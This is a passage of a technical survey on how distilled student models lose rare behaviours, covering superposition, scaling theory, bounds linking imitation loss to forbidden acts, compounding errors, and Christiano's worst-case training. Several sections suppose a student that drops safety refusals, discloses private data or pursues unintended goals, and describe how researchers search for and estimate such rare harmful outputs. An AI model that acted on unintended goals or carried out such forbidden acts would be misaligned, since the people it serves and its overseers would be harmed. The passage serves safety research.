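The simple rule, which treats capacity as room for a fixed number of items, underestimates how much a neural network can store. At each layer, a network represents the input as a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the layer's width, or number of dimensions. Many researchers think that networks represent a feature, meaning a property of the input such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space these numbers define. A space of 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Storing more features than there are dimensions, along overlapping directions, is called superposition.

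Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study from the AI company Anthropic and Harvard, demonstrated this in very small networks. Each network takes a list of feature values $x$, compresses it into a shorter list $h = Wx$, and tries to recover the original as

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The training loss weights each feature's squared error by its importance. The researchers gave one network five features and two dimensions. When most features were active at once, it stored the two most important and ignored the other three. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

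A calculation with two features and one dimension shows why rarely active features can share space. Each feature is active with probability $p$ and, when active, takes a value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The network can store the two features as opposite directions on one line, which lets it recover either one exactly when the other is inactive. When both are active they partly cancel, with an average squared error of 1/3, so the total loss is $p^2/3$. If the network stores only one feature, the loss is about $p/3$. At $p = 0.01$, sharing the line makes the loss about 100 times smaller.

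Elhage and colleagues describe this as a balance between the benefit of representing a feature and the interference it causes. They found that the network leaves a feature out, stores it in overlap with others, or gives it its own dimension, with sharp transitions between these outcomes.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, derived a general allocation rule for this setting. They define the capacity of feature $i$, whose direction is $w_i$, as

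$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself. It is 1 when no other direction overlaps with the feature's direction $w_i$, and 0.5 when the only overlapping direction has equal length and lies along the same line. The capacities of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions. At the lowest loss, a little more capacity would reduce the loss at the same rate $\lambda$ for every feature that has a partial share. That rate is at least $\lambda$ for a feature with a full dimension and at most $\lambda$ for an ignored feature. The derivation assumes only that extra capacity never raises the loss and that every permitted allocation can be achieved by some set of weights.

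They solved one simple model exactly. It squares its inputs, and every feature in it has the same kurtosis $k$, a number that is large when a feature is usually zero and occasionally strong. A feature of importance $v_i$ gets

$$C_i = \frac{(k-1)\,v_i/\lambda - 2}{k-3}$$

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. If the features are active on one input in eleven, with values of fixed size and random sign, then $k$ is 11. A feature with half the importance needed for a full dimension gets 0.375 of one, and a feature with less than a fifth of that importance gets nothing. If the features are active on one input in 1,001, the cut-off falls to a five-hundredth. When $k$ is 3 or less, each feature gets everything or nothing, as in the example of the 1,000 skills. Rarity therefore softens the cut-off a great deal in this model, although the least important features can still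 end up with no capacity.

### Learning skills in order of frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a similar ranking to explain why larger models do better. They suppose that knowledge comes in indivisible units called quanta, such as a single fact or the ability to continue a numbered sequence, and that a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. If the $k$-th quantum helps on a fraction of inputs proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, then the loss of a model with the first $n$ quanta exceeds the minimum possible loss by an amount proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. If every quantum takes the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the model's size.

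Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for six sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models all trained on the same text. At that rate, halving the number of parameters would raise the loss by about 6%, and cutting it to a tenth would raise it by about 21%. If their account is right, the first of these smaller models would have lost half of the quanta and the second nine tenths. A student's average loss can therefore look good even if it lacks many quanta, when most of the missing ones are rarely useful.

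They built an artificial test with 500 subtasks of unequal frequency. Each input names a subtask and gives 100 random bits, and the network has to tell whether three particular bits add up to an odd number. As they widened the hidden layer from 10 to 500 neurons, the networks solved more subtasks, roughly from most to least frequent, and each subtask required a rough minimum network size. The order was noisier when they varied network size than when they varied the amount of data. They suggest that a network's random starting weights influence which subtasks it learns. If so, two students of the same size could lose different rare behaviours by chance.

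The theory fits real text less well. For most words the Pythia models had to predict, the loss improved across several model sizes rather than dropping at a single one. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. When they grouped a small model's predictions into apparent skills, the group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24. The theory predicted 1.08, but the difference is within the method's uncertainty of at least 0.2.

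A student may also lack a rare skill that it has room for, because it has not trained long enough to learn it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the theory assumes the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. Under that assumption, the one-in-a-million behaviour needs about 670 times as many training steps as the 200th skill. The same paper finds that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with longer training, so the true delay may be shorter.

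The theory also treats skills as independent, as *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence from partly trained language models that they learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. A safe behaviour built from parts that the student needs anyway takes little extra capacity to keep, but it fails if any part is missing. For example, a student must know that a mixture is dangerous to decline a request for it on those grounds. If it has lost that fact, it may answer even though it still has the general habit of declining dangerous requests. An observer could mistake this loss of knowledge for a loss of good intent.

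### Does a narrow model drop rare features or blur them?

The toy network of Elhage and colleagues had few features. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, used a similar one with 10,000 features, of which 50 were active in an average input. At first they made all features equally frequent. Narrow networks still divided them into a group with clear directions and a group with almost none. As the researchers widened the network, the first group grew until it included every feature. The width at which this happens grows roughly as

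$$m^{*} \sim E\,\ln\frac{n}{E}$$

where $n$ is the number of features and $E$ the average number active at once. With their numbers the expression equals 265, and the true width is that figure times a constant of moderate size. A few hundred dimensions can thus represent 10,000 features, provided that few of them are active together.

When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, networks represented the frequent ones first and the rare ones last, and only wider networks represented them all. Even in networks wide enough to represent every feature, frequent features got more space and had less interference. The network filters out the extra interference on rarer features partly by setting stricter thresholds for them.

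A student below the critical width may therefore lose a rare safety feature, while a narrow student above that width keeps a blurred version. Unrelated features may set off the blurred feature, or a weak signal may fail to cross the threshold. A student that has lost the feature will fail on every input that needs it, whereas one with a blurred feature may respond correctly to blatant cases and miss subtle ones.

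In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found that what a toy network kept depended on weight decay, a training setting that shrinks a network's weights at each step. With strong decay, the network kept only the most frequent features, about as many as it had dimensions. With little or negative decay, a network of the same width represented nearly all the features, with overlaps, and had a lower loss. In this second case, the loss fell in inverse proportion to width, as it did in four families of open language models. This suggests that language models represent features imprecisely more than they drop them, and that what a student loses depends on training settings as well as on its size.

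The evidence from real models covers only part of each network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives the fitted exponent for the language models as 0.91, where exact inverse proportion would be 1. It adds that the measurements concern the head, the final layer that turns the hidden state into scores for the next word, and don't identify what drives the loss elsewhere. The head keeps a direction for each of some 50,000 words and word pieces, and the result may not carry over to directions for a teacher's rare cautions.

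*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* applies the same ideas to distillation. The researchers estimated that a Pythia model with 1,024 dimensions uses about 28,700 features at one of its middle layers, and calculated that a student with 128 dimensions could hold only 3,446 of them. They trained students of five widths. The final loss was 1.320 nats per word piece for the narrowest student and 0.586 for the widest, which was as wide as the teacher. Simple classifiers that read the students' hidden states could still detect all six broad concepts tested, such as French text, sport and legal language, and their accuracy changed by an average of only 1.27 percentage points at the narrowest width. These concepts are common, so the result fits the idea that students lose rarer, finer features first, but the researchers did not check which individual features were lost.

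Some of the paper's claims need care. The widest student had the same width and depth as the teacher, so it could have copied the teacher exactly, and its loss of 0.586 cannot come from a shortage of capacity. It is more likely that training stopped short of the best solution. The abstract claims a median accuracy above 93% for the formula on toy networks, but the results section gives 93.9% as the average percentage error, which would make the predictions poor.

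*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the number of facts a model can memorise grows linearly with its size, which supports treating capacity as a budget. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's size and a topic's frequency together affect recall. They asked 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from fewer than 50 publications to millions, and checked almost 9,000 of the answers. Across the 16 models in their main analysis, which had 1 to 405 billion parameters, accuracy rose with both the model's size and the number of publications on the topic. The rise followed an S-shaped curve with no sharp cut-off, and the two factors together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy.

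In the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in size raised one model family's accuracy score by about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. A tenfold increase in a topic's literature raised scores by about 0.08 across families. At those rates, a topic would need about 600 times as much literature to offset a tenfold reduction in model size. Smith and colleagues caution that their data are consistent with the theory of overlapping features but do not rule out other explanations. The smallest models recalled almost nothing accurately and filled in a template with invented references, so they gave fluent answers even on the topics they knew least about.

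### What toy models can show about language models

Toy models can establish that a mechanism is possible and show the direction of its effect. Researchers choose the features, so they can see exactly which ones a network has dropped, and they can change width, frequency or importance one at a time. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a large language model, or knows how often each one matters and how much losing it would hurt performance. The cut-off at 1 input in 1,500 is therefore an illustration, and a developer cannot look up the equivalent number for a real student model. Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

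Most of the toy networks also have to reproduce a list of features they are given, while a language model has to work out the features from text and compute with them over many layers. Scherlis and colleagues studied computation, but only in one layer with a single number as output. The toy networks' losses are squared errors. Most of the theory also assumes that training finds the best allocation of capacity, but experiments by Stanton and colleagues on students the same size as their teacher give reason to doubt this.

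The assumption that features are independent is perhaps the simplification that matters most for safety. In real text, features come in clusters. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features are correlated, their overlap can strengthen the signal instead of adding noise. A rare feature that usually accompanies common ones might therefore survive more easily than the simple rule predicts, but it might also merge with them. A student could store "a question about drug doses" and "a question about a fatal drug dose" in almost the same direction, and would then handle the topic well but fail to tell the two kinds of question apart.

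### Changing the weights

Developers can change what a student keeps by reweighting, which means multiplying the loss on chosen inputs by a constant. In the example of the 1,000 skills, a weight just above 670 makes the student keep the safety behaviour instead of the 200th skill, and the loss on ordinary inputs rises only from 0.2147 to 0.2154. Keeping 100 such rare behaviours would require a weight of more than 1,300 and would raise the ordinary loss to 0.307.

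Oversampling shows the student the chosen inputs more often. Its average effect on a training step is the same as reweighting's, but the steps vary less. Say the student trains on batches of 1,000 inputs. A one-in-a-million input turns up in about one batch in 1,000, and if developers give it 670 times the usual weight, it makes up about 40% of that batch's weight. If they instead show it 670 times as often, it turns up in about half of all batches, with an ordinary weight. But repeating the same few examples may only teach the student to memorise them. Distillation has an advantage here, because developers can write new inputs of the same kind and have the teacher answer them.

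Worst-group training avoids having to choose a weight. Developers divide the inputs into groups $g$ and minimise the largest average loss in any group:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;L_g(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters. In the example, let the ordinary inputs form one group and the safety inputs another. A student without the safety behaviour has a loss of 1 on the safety group and 0.215 on the ordinary group, so the worst case is 1. Giving up the 200th skill for the safety behaviour brings the worst case down to 0.2154. How rare the safety group is makes no difference.

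With this method, the student may use most of its capacity on a group so hard that it can barely improve there. If the student trains on the teacher's text without seeing the teacher's probabilities, a group in which the teacher's wording varies a lot will keep a high loss even for a perfect copy, and may take up capacity without benefit. Developers also have to define the groups in advance, and a danger they have not thought of stays hidden inside a larger group whose average looks fine.

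### When weights make little difference

Weighting some training inputs more heavily than others matters when a student model can't fit them all. Suppose a model has one adjustable number $\theta$, which should be 0 on 99% of inputs and 1 on the other 1%. With squared error, the best choice is $\theta = 0.01$, which is almost useless on the rare inputs. If developers weight those inputs 99 times more heavily, the best choice becomes 0.5. If the model has two numbers and can use a different one for each kind of input, the best choices are 0 and 1, which give no error. Any positive weights lead to the same choices, because zero error multiplied by a weight is still zero.

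Large classifiers can often separate all their training examples. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) trained image classifiers and found that importance weights had surprisingly little effect when the network could do this, even with 5% of each class deliberately mislabelled. Changing the mix of classes in the training data did affect how often the networks predicted each class. Reweighting and resampling are therefore not always interchangeable, although they give the same training objective on average.

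*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated part of this with simple artificial data. When a straight line could separate the two classes, importance weights moved the boundary early in training, but it later settled where it would have been without them. When no straight line could separate the classes, a linear model kept favouring the class with the higher weight to the end of training. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) explains that stopping training early or strongly penalising large weights in the network also preserves the effect, because the network then never fits the training data completely, but that this may not improve results on new inputs.

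A student too small to copy its teacher resembles a linear model trained on data it cannot separate, so reweighting examples should affect it more than it affects a large classifier. Matching a teacher's probabilities is also harder than classifying each example correctly, which leaves more error for the weights to act on. But a student that cannot learn everything its teacher does can still fit a few thousand safety examples perfectly. Once its loss on those examples is close to zero, raising their weight will have almost no effect, and developers will need new examples that the student still gets wrong.

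## Theory of what a low imitation loss guarantees on rare inputs

Developers can reweight training data only for the dangers they have thought of. For everything else, they rely on the imitation loss $L$. A low loss limits how far a student can depart from its teacher, but the limit weakens as inputs get rarer.

### From the average to a rare set of inputs

The KL divergence is never negative, so good copying on one input cannot cancel bad copying on another. If a set of inputs $R$ makes up a fraction $p$ of the training distribution, and the student's average divergence on it is $L_R$, then the set contributes $p\,L_R$ to the total. It follows that

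$$L_R \le \frac{L}{p}$$

If a student has a very low loss of 0.001 nats, its average divergence from the teacher is at most 0.1 nats on a kind of input that makes up 1% of the distribution. For a kind that makes up one input in a million, the limit is 1,000 nats, which rules out almost nothing. The student in the earlier example almost never declines a dangerous request, yet it diverges from its teacher by only 4.5 nats on those requests. If they are one input in a million, this adds about 0.000005 nats to the loss.

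The cap rules out that failure only when the requests make up more than about one in 4,500 inputs. To rule it out for requests that make up one in a million inputs, the student's loss would have to be below 0.0000045. Real students have much higher losses. The best one in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* finished above 0.5 nats per word piece.

The inequality also applies to the true average loss over the training distribution, which developers can only estimate. A test set of 100,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of containing no example of a one-in-a-million request. Users may also send a different mix of inputs from the one in training. If no kind of input is more than 100 times as common in use as in training, the average loss in use is at most $100L$, or 0.1 nats here. No value of $L$ limits what the student does with inputs that could never appear in training.

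### Acts that the teacher never performs

Safety often depends on a system never doing certain things, such as sending a client's medical file to a stranger. A low imitation loss limits such acts, but how strongly depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Ordinary distillation uses the forward direction, which weights each difference between the two models by the teacher's probabilities.

Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the student performs the forbidden act on input $x$. Sort all possible outputs into those that include the act and those that don't. Merging outputs in this way can never increase a KL divergence. The teacher's two probabilities are 0 and 1, and the student's are $q(x)$ and $1-q(x)$, so the divergence on $x$ is at least $-\ln(1-q(x))$. This function curves upwards, so its average over inputs is at least its value at the average, $\bar q$. Hence $L \ge -\ln(1-\bar q)$,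 or

$$\bar q \le 1 - e^{-L}$$

At a loss of 0.001 the cap is about 0.1%. A service that handles a million inputs a day could therefore see 1,000 forbidden acts a day from a student whose teacher never commits one. The student reaches the cap by spreading the act evenly and copying the teacher perfectly the rest of the time. Concentrating the act on a few inputs uses up the same loss with fewer acts in total:

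| Share of inputs affected | Chance of the act on each of them | Acts per million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.144% | 50% | 721 |
| 0.022% | 99% | 215 |
| 0.011% | 99.99% | 109 |

All four students have a loss of 0.001. The last may be the most dangerous despite its low total, because anyone who finds one of the affected inputs can almost always use it to trigger the act.

Reverse KL weights each discrepancy by the student's own probabilities. Its term $p_S \ln(p_S/p_T)$ is infinite when the student gives some probability to an output that the teacher gives none. On any input in the distribution, a student with a finite reverse KL therefore never produces an output that the teacher would never produce. But it may drop things the teacher does. If the teacher adds a warning to half its answers and the student never does, the reverse KL is only 0.69 nats, while the forward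 KL is infinite.

Language models almost never give an output a probability of exactly zero, which makes the contrast between forward and reverse KL less sharp. If the teacher performs the act once in a million inputs, a reverse KL of 0.001 still allows the student about 226 acts per million, compared with 1,007 under forward KL. If the teacher's rate is one in a billion, the same reverse KL allows about 96 per million. Developers also have to estimate the reverse KL of long answers from samples of the student's output. If the student performs the act once in a million answers and they sample 100,000, the sample will probably not include it, and their estimate will then leave out the large penalty.

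Developers usually report the loss per word piece, but the divergence for a whole answer is the sum over its pieces, measured on the teacher's text. For an answer of 500 pieces, 0.001 nats per piece adds up to 0.5 nats, and the upper limit on the share of the student's answers that contain something the teacher would never write rises to 39%.

### Mistakes that lead to further mistakes

When a student acts over many steps, an early error can put it in a situation that the teacher never encountered. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss of performance can grow with the square of the task's length. If the student errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations that the teacher's behaviour leads to, the chance of at least one error over $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$. An error can spoil up to $T$ steps, so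 the expected number of spoiled steps is at most $T^2\varepsilon$.

For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in 1,000, the bound is 10 spoiled steps. The expected number is 4.9 if the student never recovers from its first error, and 0.1 if each error spoils only the step on which it happens.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a way to get closer to the better figure, which they called DAgger. The student first trains on the teacher's demonstrations and then attempts the task itself. The teacher marks what it would have done in each situation the student reached, the researchers add these corrections to the training data, and the student trains again on everything collected so far. On-policy distillation of language models follows the same idea. If $\varepsilon$ now stands for the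 error rate in the student's own situations, the extra cost is at most

$$u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. An assistant that opens the wrong folder can close it, so $u$ is about 1. If it deletes the only copy of a firm's accounts, even a perfect teacher cannot repair the damage, and $u$ may be as large as $T$. Ross and colleagues point out that in this worst case the bound is no better than before. Corrections thus help most with mistakes that a system can undo, and high-stakes mistakes often cannot be undone.

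Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that for every learner there is some task on which the shortfall grows with the square of the task's length, even if the learner can ask the teacher what to do in every situation it visits. The difficulty therefore does not come from a poor choice of algorithm. The proof relies on situations that never came up in training, where the learner knows neither what the teacher would do nor what its own actions would lead to. A learner that knows in advance how its environment responds to actions can do better than this.

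These are worst cases, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that they are too pessimistic for one important class of students. The result holds when the teacher is deterministic, the student's model class contains an exact copy of it, and the same network acts at every step. If the student trains with the logarithmic loss, as language models do, its error over a whole task depends on the number of demonstrations and the richness of the model class, but not on the task's length. The error per step must therefore shrink as tasks get longer, so $T^2\varepsilon$ grows only in proportion to $T$. In simulated walking and an Atari game, students did as well or better on longer tasks, but results were more mixed in a simplified test of text generation.

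### When no student can copy the teacher

A student that is too small for its teacher violates the assumption that the model class contains an exact copy. Learning theorists call a problem realizable when the assumption holds and misspecified when it fails. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied the misspecified case and gave the distillation of a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example of it. They measure the distance between teacher and student over whole sequences by the squared Hellinger distance,

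$$D^2 = \sum_y \left(\sqrt{p_T(y)} - \sqrt{p_S(y)}\right)^2$$

which runs from 0 for identical behaviour to 2 for behaviour with nothing in common. They then compare the student that training produces with the best student in the class. For sequences of length $H$, training on the next word with the logarithmic loss can yield a student whose squared distance is about $H$ times that of the best one. If the best student were at 0.0001, a student trained on sequences of 1,000 words could end up around 0.1, give or take a constant factor.

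An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model class contains only two students, and answers are 1,000 words long. Student C matches the teacher exactly on 9,999 questions out of 10,000 and diverges by 1 nat per word on the remaining one. On every question, student D does something the teacher never does 8.6% of the time and otherwise copies the teacher exactly. C's average loss is 0.0001 × 1,000, or 0.1 nats, and D's is 0.09, so training selects D, although D is more than 400 times worse by Hellinger distance.

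Here a long rare answer had a large effect on the loss, while other rare failures hardly affect it, because the errors occur in different places. Forward KL scores the student along the teacher's text. If the teacher refuses a request, a student inclined to comply diverges sharply on the first few words of the refusal but may continue the rest correctly. The loss then stays at around 4.5 nats, however long the harmful answer would have been. Next-word training can therefore give too much weight to some rare inputs and almost none to others.

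Rohatgi and colleagues found a different estimator that avoids the growth with length entirely, but it compares every candidate student with every other over whole sequences, which makes it impractical for large models. They also show that no method that adds up losses word by word can avoid the growth in general, although their worst case uses a student class that misses the teacher by an exponentially small amount. For simple linear models, no efficient algorithm can remove most of the growth if a standard assumption in cryptography holds. One of their improvements suits distillation well because it uses the teacher's probabilities for each word. Mixing a small share of these into the student's probabilities during training removes the failures that arise when a student gives almost no probability to something the teacher outputs.

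### Errors over repeated rounds

A second distillation can add to the errors of the first, and KL divergences do not simply add up along a chain. If a teacher never performs some act and each of three successive students has a forward loss of 0.001 against the model it imitates, the students could perform the act at rates of up to 0.10%, 0.31% and 0.63%. The third student's limit is more than six times the first's.

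Iterated amplification adds another source of growth, because each new teacher consults several copies of the last student. This is one way in which a small chance of failure could grow exponentially, as Christiano warned it might. Say each teacher asks five subquestions, a single bad subanswer spoils the result, and each distillation adds a new failure rate $\eta$. Then the failure rate $\delta_n$ after round $n$ satisfies

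$$\delta_{n+1} \le 5\,\delta_n + \eta$$

If the first system is faultless, six rounds multiply $\eta$ by up to 3,906, so a rate of one in a million per round can grow to nearly 0.4%.

If the overseer can tolerate one bad subanswer and the copies fail independently, the failure rate stays close to $\eta$. The chance that two of five copies fail is then about $10\,\delta_n^2$, which is negligible when $\delta_n$ is one in a million. But copies of one student share their parameters and tend to fail on the same inputs, so asking five of them the same question gives much less protection than it would if their failures were independent. An overseer would need to phrase the question in different ways or check the answers by other means.

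### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator with a guarantee about rare bad events. The imitator acts in a world that never resets and keeps learning from the teacher while it works, whereas most earlier theory assumed that the learner could restart its task after a disaster.

The imitator holds a list of candidate models of the teacher and updates the weight of each as it watches the teacher act. At every step it considers the candidates that are still plausible. For each available action it takes the lowest probability that any of them assigns, and acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks the teacher to choose. In the following invented case, three models remain plausible:

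| | Train | Plane | Coach | Ask the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | |
| Model 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | |
| Imitator | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |

If one of the three plausible teachers is the true teacher, the imitator never chooses an action unaided more often than the teacher would choose it. It never books a coach unaided, because one of the three would never book one. Cohen and colleagues prove that requests for help become rarer over time.

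Their main theorem concerns a bad event $B$ within the first $t$ steps. Let $P_T(B)$ be its probability if the teacher acted throughout, $w$ the weight that the imitator gives the true teacher at the start, $m$ the number of available actions, and $\alpha$ the threshold of plausibility. The true teacher stays among the plausible models throughout with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. The probability that it does so and $B$ still happens is at most

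$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^2 s}{27\,P_T(B)} - 3\ln\ln\left(1+\dfrac{(t^2 s)^{1/3}}{3\,P_T(B)^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}} \qquad \text{with} \qquad s = \frac{m}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

As the event becomes less likely under the teacher, this bound falls to zero, but only about as fast as the inverse cube of a logarithm. The theorem also requires that the environment respond to an action the same way whoever chose it. A separate result bounds a reverse KL divergence, with the imitator first and the teacher second, which allows events that only the teacher would cause but rules out events that only the imitator would cause.

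In an example of the method, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million candidate models of her taste. It was tested in 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, and most steps involved no client. It asked her for an average of 487 decisions per run, about 4% of the roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client ever quit.

The theorem gives no useful guarantee at these settings. With 17 actions, equal starting weights and the researchers' $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$, the product $t^2 s$ is about $2 \times 10^{59}$, so the bound drops below 1 only for events whose probability under the teacher is smaller than $e^{-6\times10^{19}}$. The theorem is valuable because it shows that a guarantee of this kind is possible. The good results in the restaurant task were found by experiment.

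For distillation, the larger obstacle is the assumption that the teacher is one of the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues call often infeasible and name as a main weakness. If every candidate is too small to distinguish a question about a drug dose from one about a fatal dose, they will all predict the same answer, one that the teacher would never give. If we then take the lowest probability that any candidate gives each possible answer, these will add up to nearly one, and the imitator will answer without consulting the teacher. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that an imitator would still be safe if the closest available candidate rarely caused the bad event, but they do not prove it. Including the teacher among the candidates would restore the guarantee, but evaluating an exact copy of a large model takes as much compute as running it. The scheme is therefore more attractive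 when the teacher is a person, whose time is scarce. Practical systems that hand over difficult inputs use measures of uncertainty that take less compute.

### Training against the worst case

Good average performance cannot rule out a rare catastrophe, so Christiano argued in 2018 that developers would need other methods to control worst-case behaviour. He thought the difficulty of doing this was among the most likely reasons that alignment might prove impossible. In his view, developers need to eliminate only malign failures, in which a system competently pursues a goal that nobody intended, and can tolerate benign ones, in which it merely performs badly. He hoped that an amplified overseer, more capable than the student, could recognise a malign failure when shown one.

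Adversarial training is one of Christiano's three approaches. A person or another model searches for inputs on which the student fails badly, and the student trains on them. He illustrated its limit by supposing that the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find. A day of searching would find 16 failures and a year only 24, while more would keep appearing outside the laboratory.

In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this approach on a classifier that had to block any continuation of a story in which somebody got hurt. Contractors searched for injuries that it missed, with and without a software tool, and the researchers trained it on the examples the contractors found. Afterwards, the contractors could still find new failures, but they needed 26 minutes instead of 13 with the tool, and 44 instead of 20 without it. The classifier's performance on ordinary text did not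 suffer.

Verification would replace the search with a mathematical proof that no input leads to a catastrophic output. Proving anything about a large network is difficult, and the proof also requires a formal definition of "catastrophic". Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the definition and proving that the fast student never does what that model would reject. This would be distillation with a guarantee on every input. Another researcher objected that such a proof might need far more calls to the slow model than training does. Christiano replied that the overhead could be small if the task uses almost all of the model's capacity and the property is easy to satisfy, meaning that some model near any given one has it. His argument depends on good intent using little of the model's capacity.

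The third approach is interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Christiano expected it to reveal malign failures more readily than benign ones, because the mechanism that produces a malign failure, such as one that makes hidden plans, must also have been useful in training. He also warned that training against every failure investigators can recognise may leave only the failures they can't recognise. He thought that unless developers had great confidence in their methods, they should treat the discovery of even one malign failure as a near miss and rethink the project.

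### Estimating how often rare failures happen

A less ambitious aim is to measure the failure rate. With plain sampling, a developer needs about three million outputs without a single case to be 95% confident that a behaviour occurs less than once in a million outputs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training a model to behave well makes bad outputs this rare, so testing almost never turns them up but widespread use will.

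Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of queries to estimate the risk of an unwanted behaviour. For each query, they measure the probability $p$, however small, that it produces the behaviour. They found that each time the number of queries grows tenfold, $-\ln(-\ln p)$ for the query with the highest $p$ rises by a roughly constant amount.

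In an invented example, the worst 1% of 1,000 test queries each have a probability $p$ of at least one in a million of producing the behaviour, and the worst 0.1% at least one in 10,000, so $-\ln p$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again for each further tenfold increase in queries gives 4.1 at 100,000 queries, which predicts that the worst of them would produce the behaviour 1.7% of the time.

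Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, and their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their tests of the worst query, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they give developers false confidence. The researchers tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test set. They also assumed that users send the same kinds of queries as the evaluators, which is false when an attacker adapts to the model.

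Other methods estimate the chance that one fixed request eventually produces a bad answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, chose the most probable token at each step, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of requests. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Errors by the automatic judge may explain part of the increase. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates near one in 10,000 from only 500 samples by reweighting samples from altered versions of each model. Harmless rewording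 of a request sometimes changed the rate by several orders of magnitude, so a low rate for one wording is weak evidence of a low rate for another.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion. In the group of events that was easiest to check, the method needed on average less than an 800th of the computation of plain sampling when probabilities were below one in ten million. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for a small model were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The researchers chose events whose probabilities they could verify independently, and the larger of their two models had only 2.6 billion parameters, so the accuracy may not carry over to complex harms in large systems. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event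 Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model instead of building an altered one, and spends more computation on partly written answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that assuming a model's internal activations are independent once their correlations have been removed mainly leads to overestimates for rare events, which err on the side of caution. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, use extreme amounts of computing resources, with as few as 200 evaluations. These estimates are for an artificial distribution of prompts, which allows fair comparisons between models but does not give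 the rate that users would encounter.

For a distilled model, these methods would be most informative if developers used them to estimate how often the teacher and the student show the same rare behaviour on the same requests. If a teacher discloses private data once in ten million answers and its student does so once in 10,000, the student discloses it a thousand times as often, but this difference adds almost nothing to the imitation loss. But developers have to choose in advance which behaviour to look for, so they would get no estimate for a failure that nobody had thought to describe.

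## Experiments on which abilities a student loses first

According to the allocation rule, a small student keeps the skills that lower its average loss the most and loses the rest, so rare skills are the most likely to be lost. To test this, researchers have to compare the teacher and student on particular kinds of input. Some of the early evidence comes from image classifiers.

### Rare classes and copied mistakes

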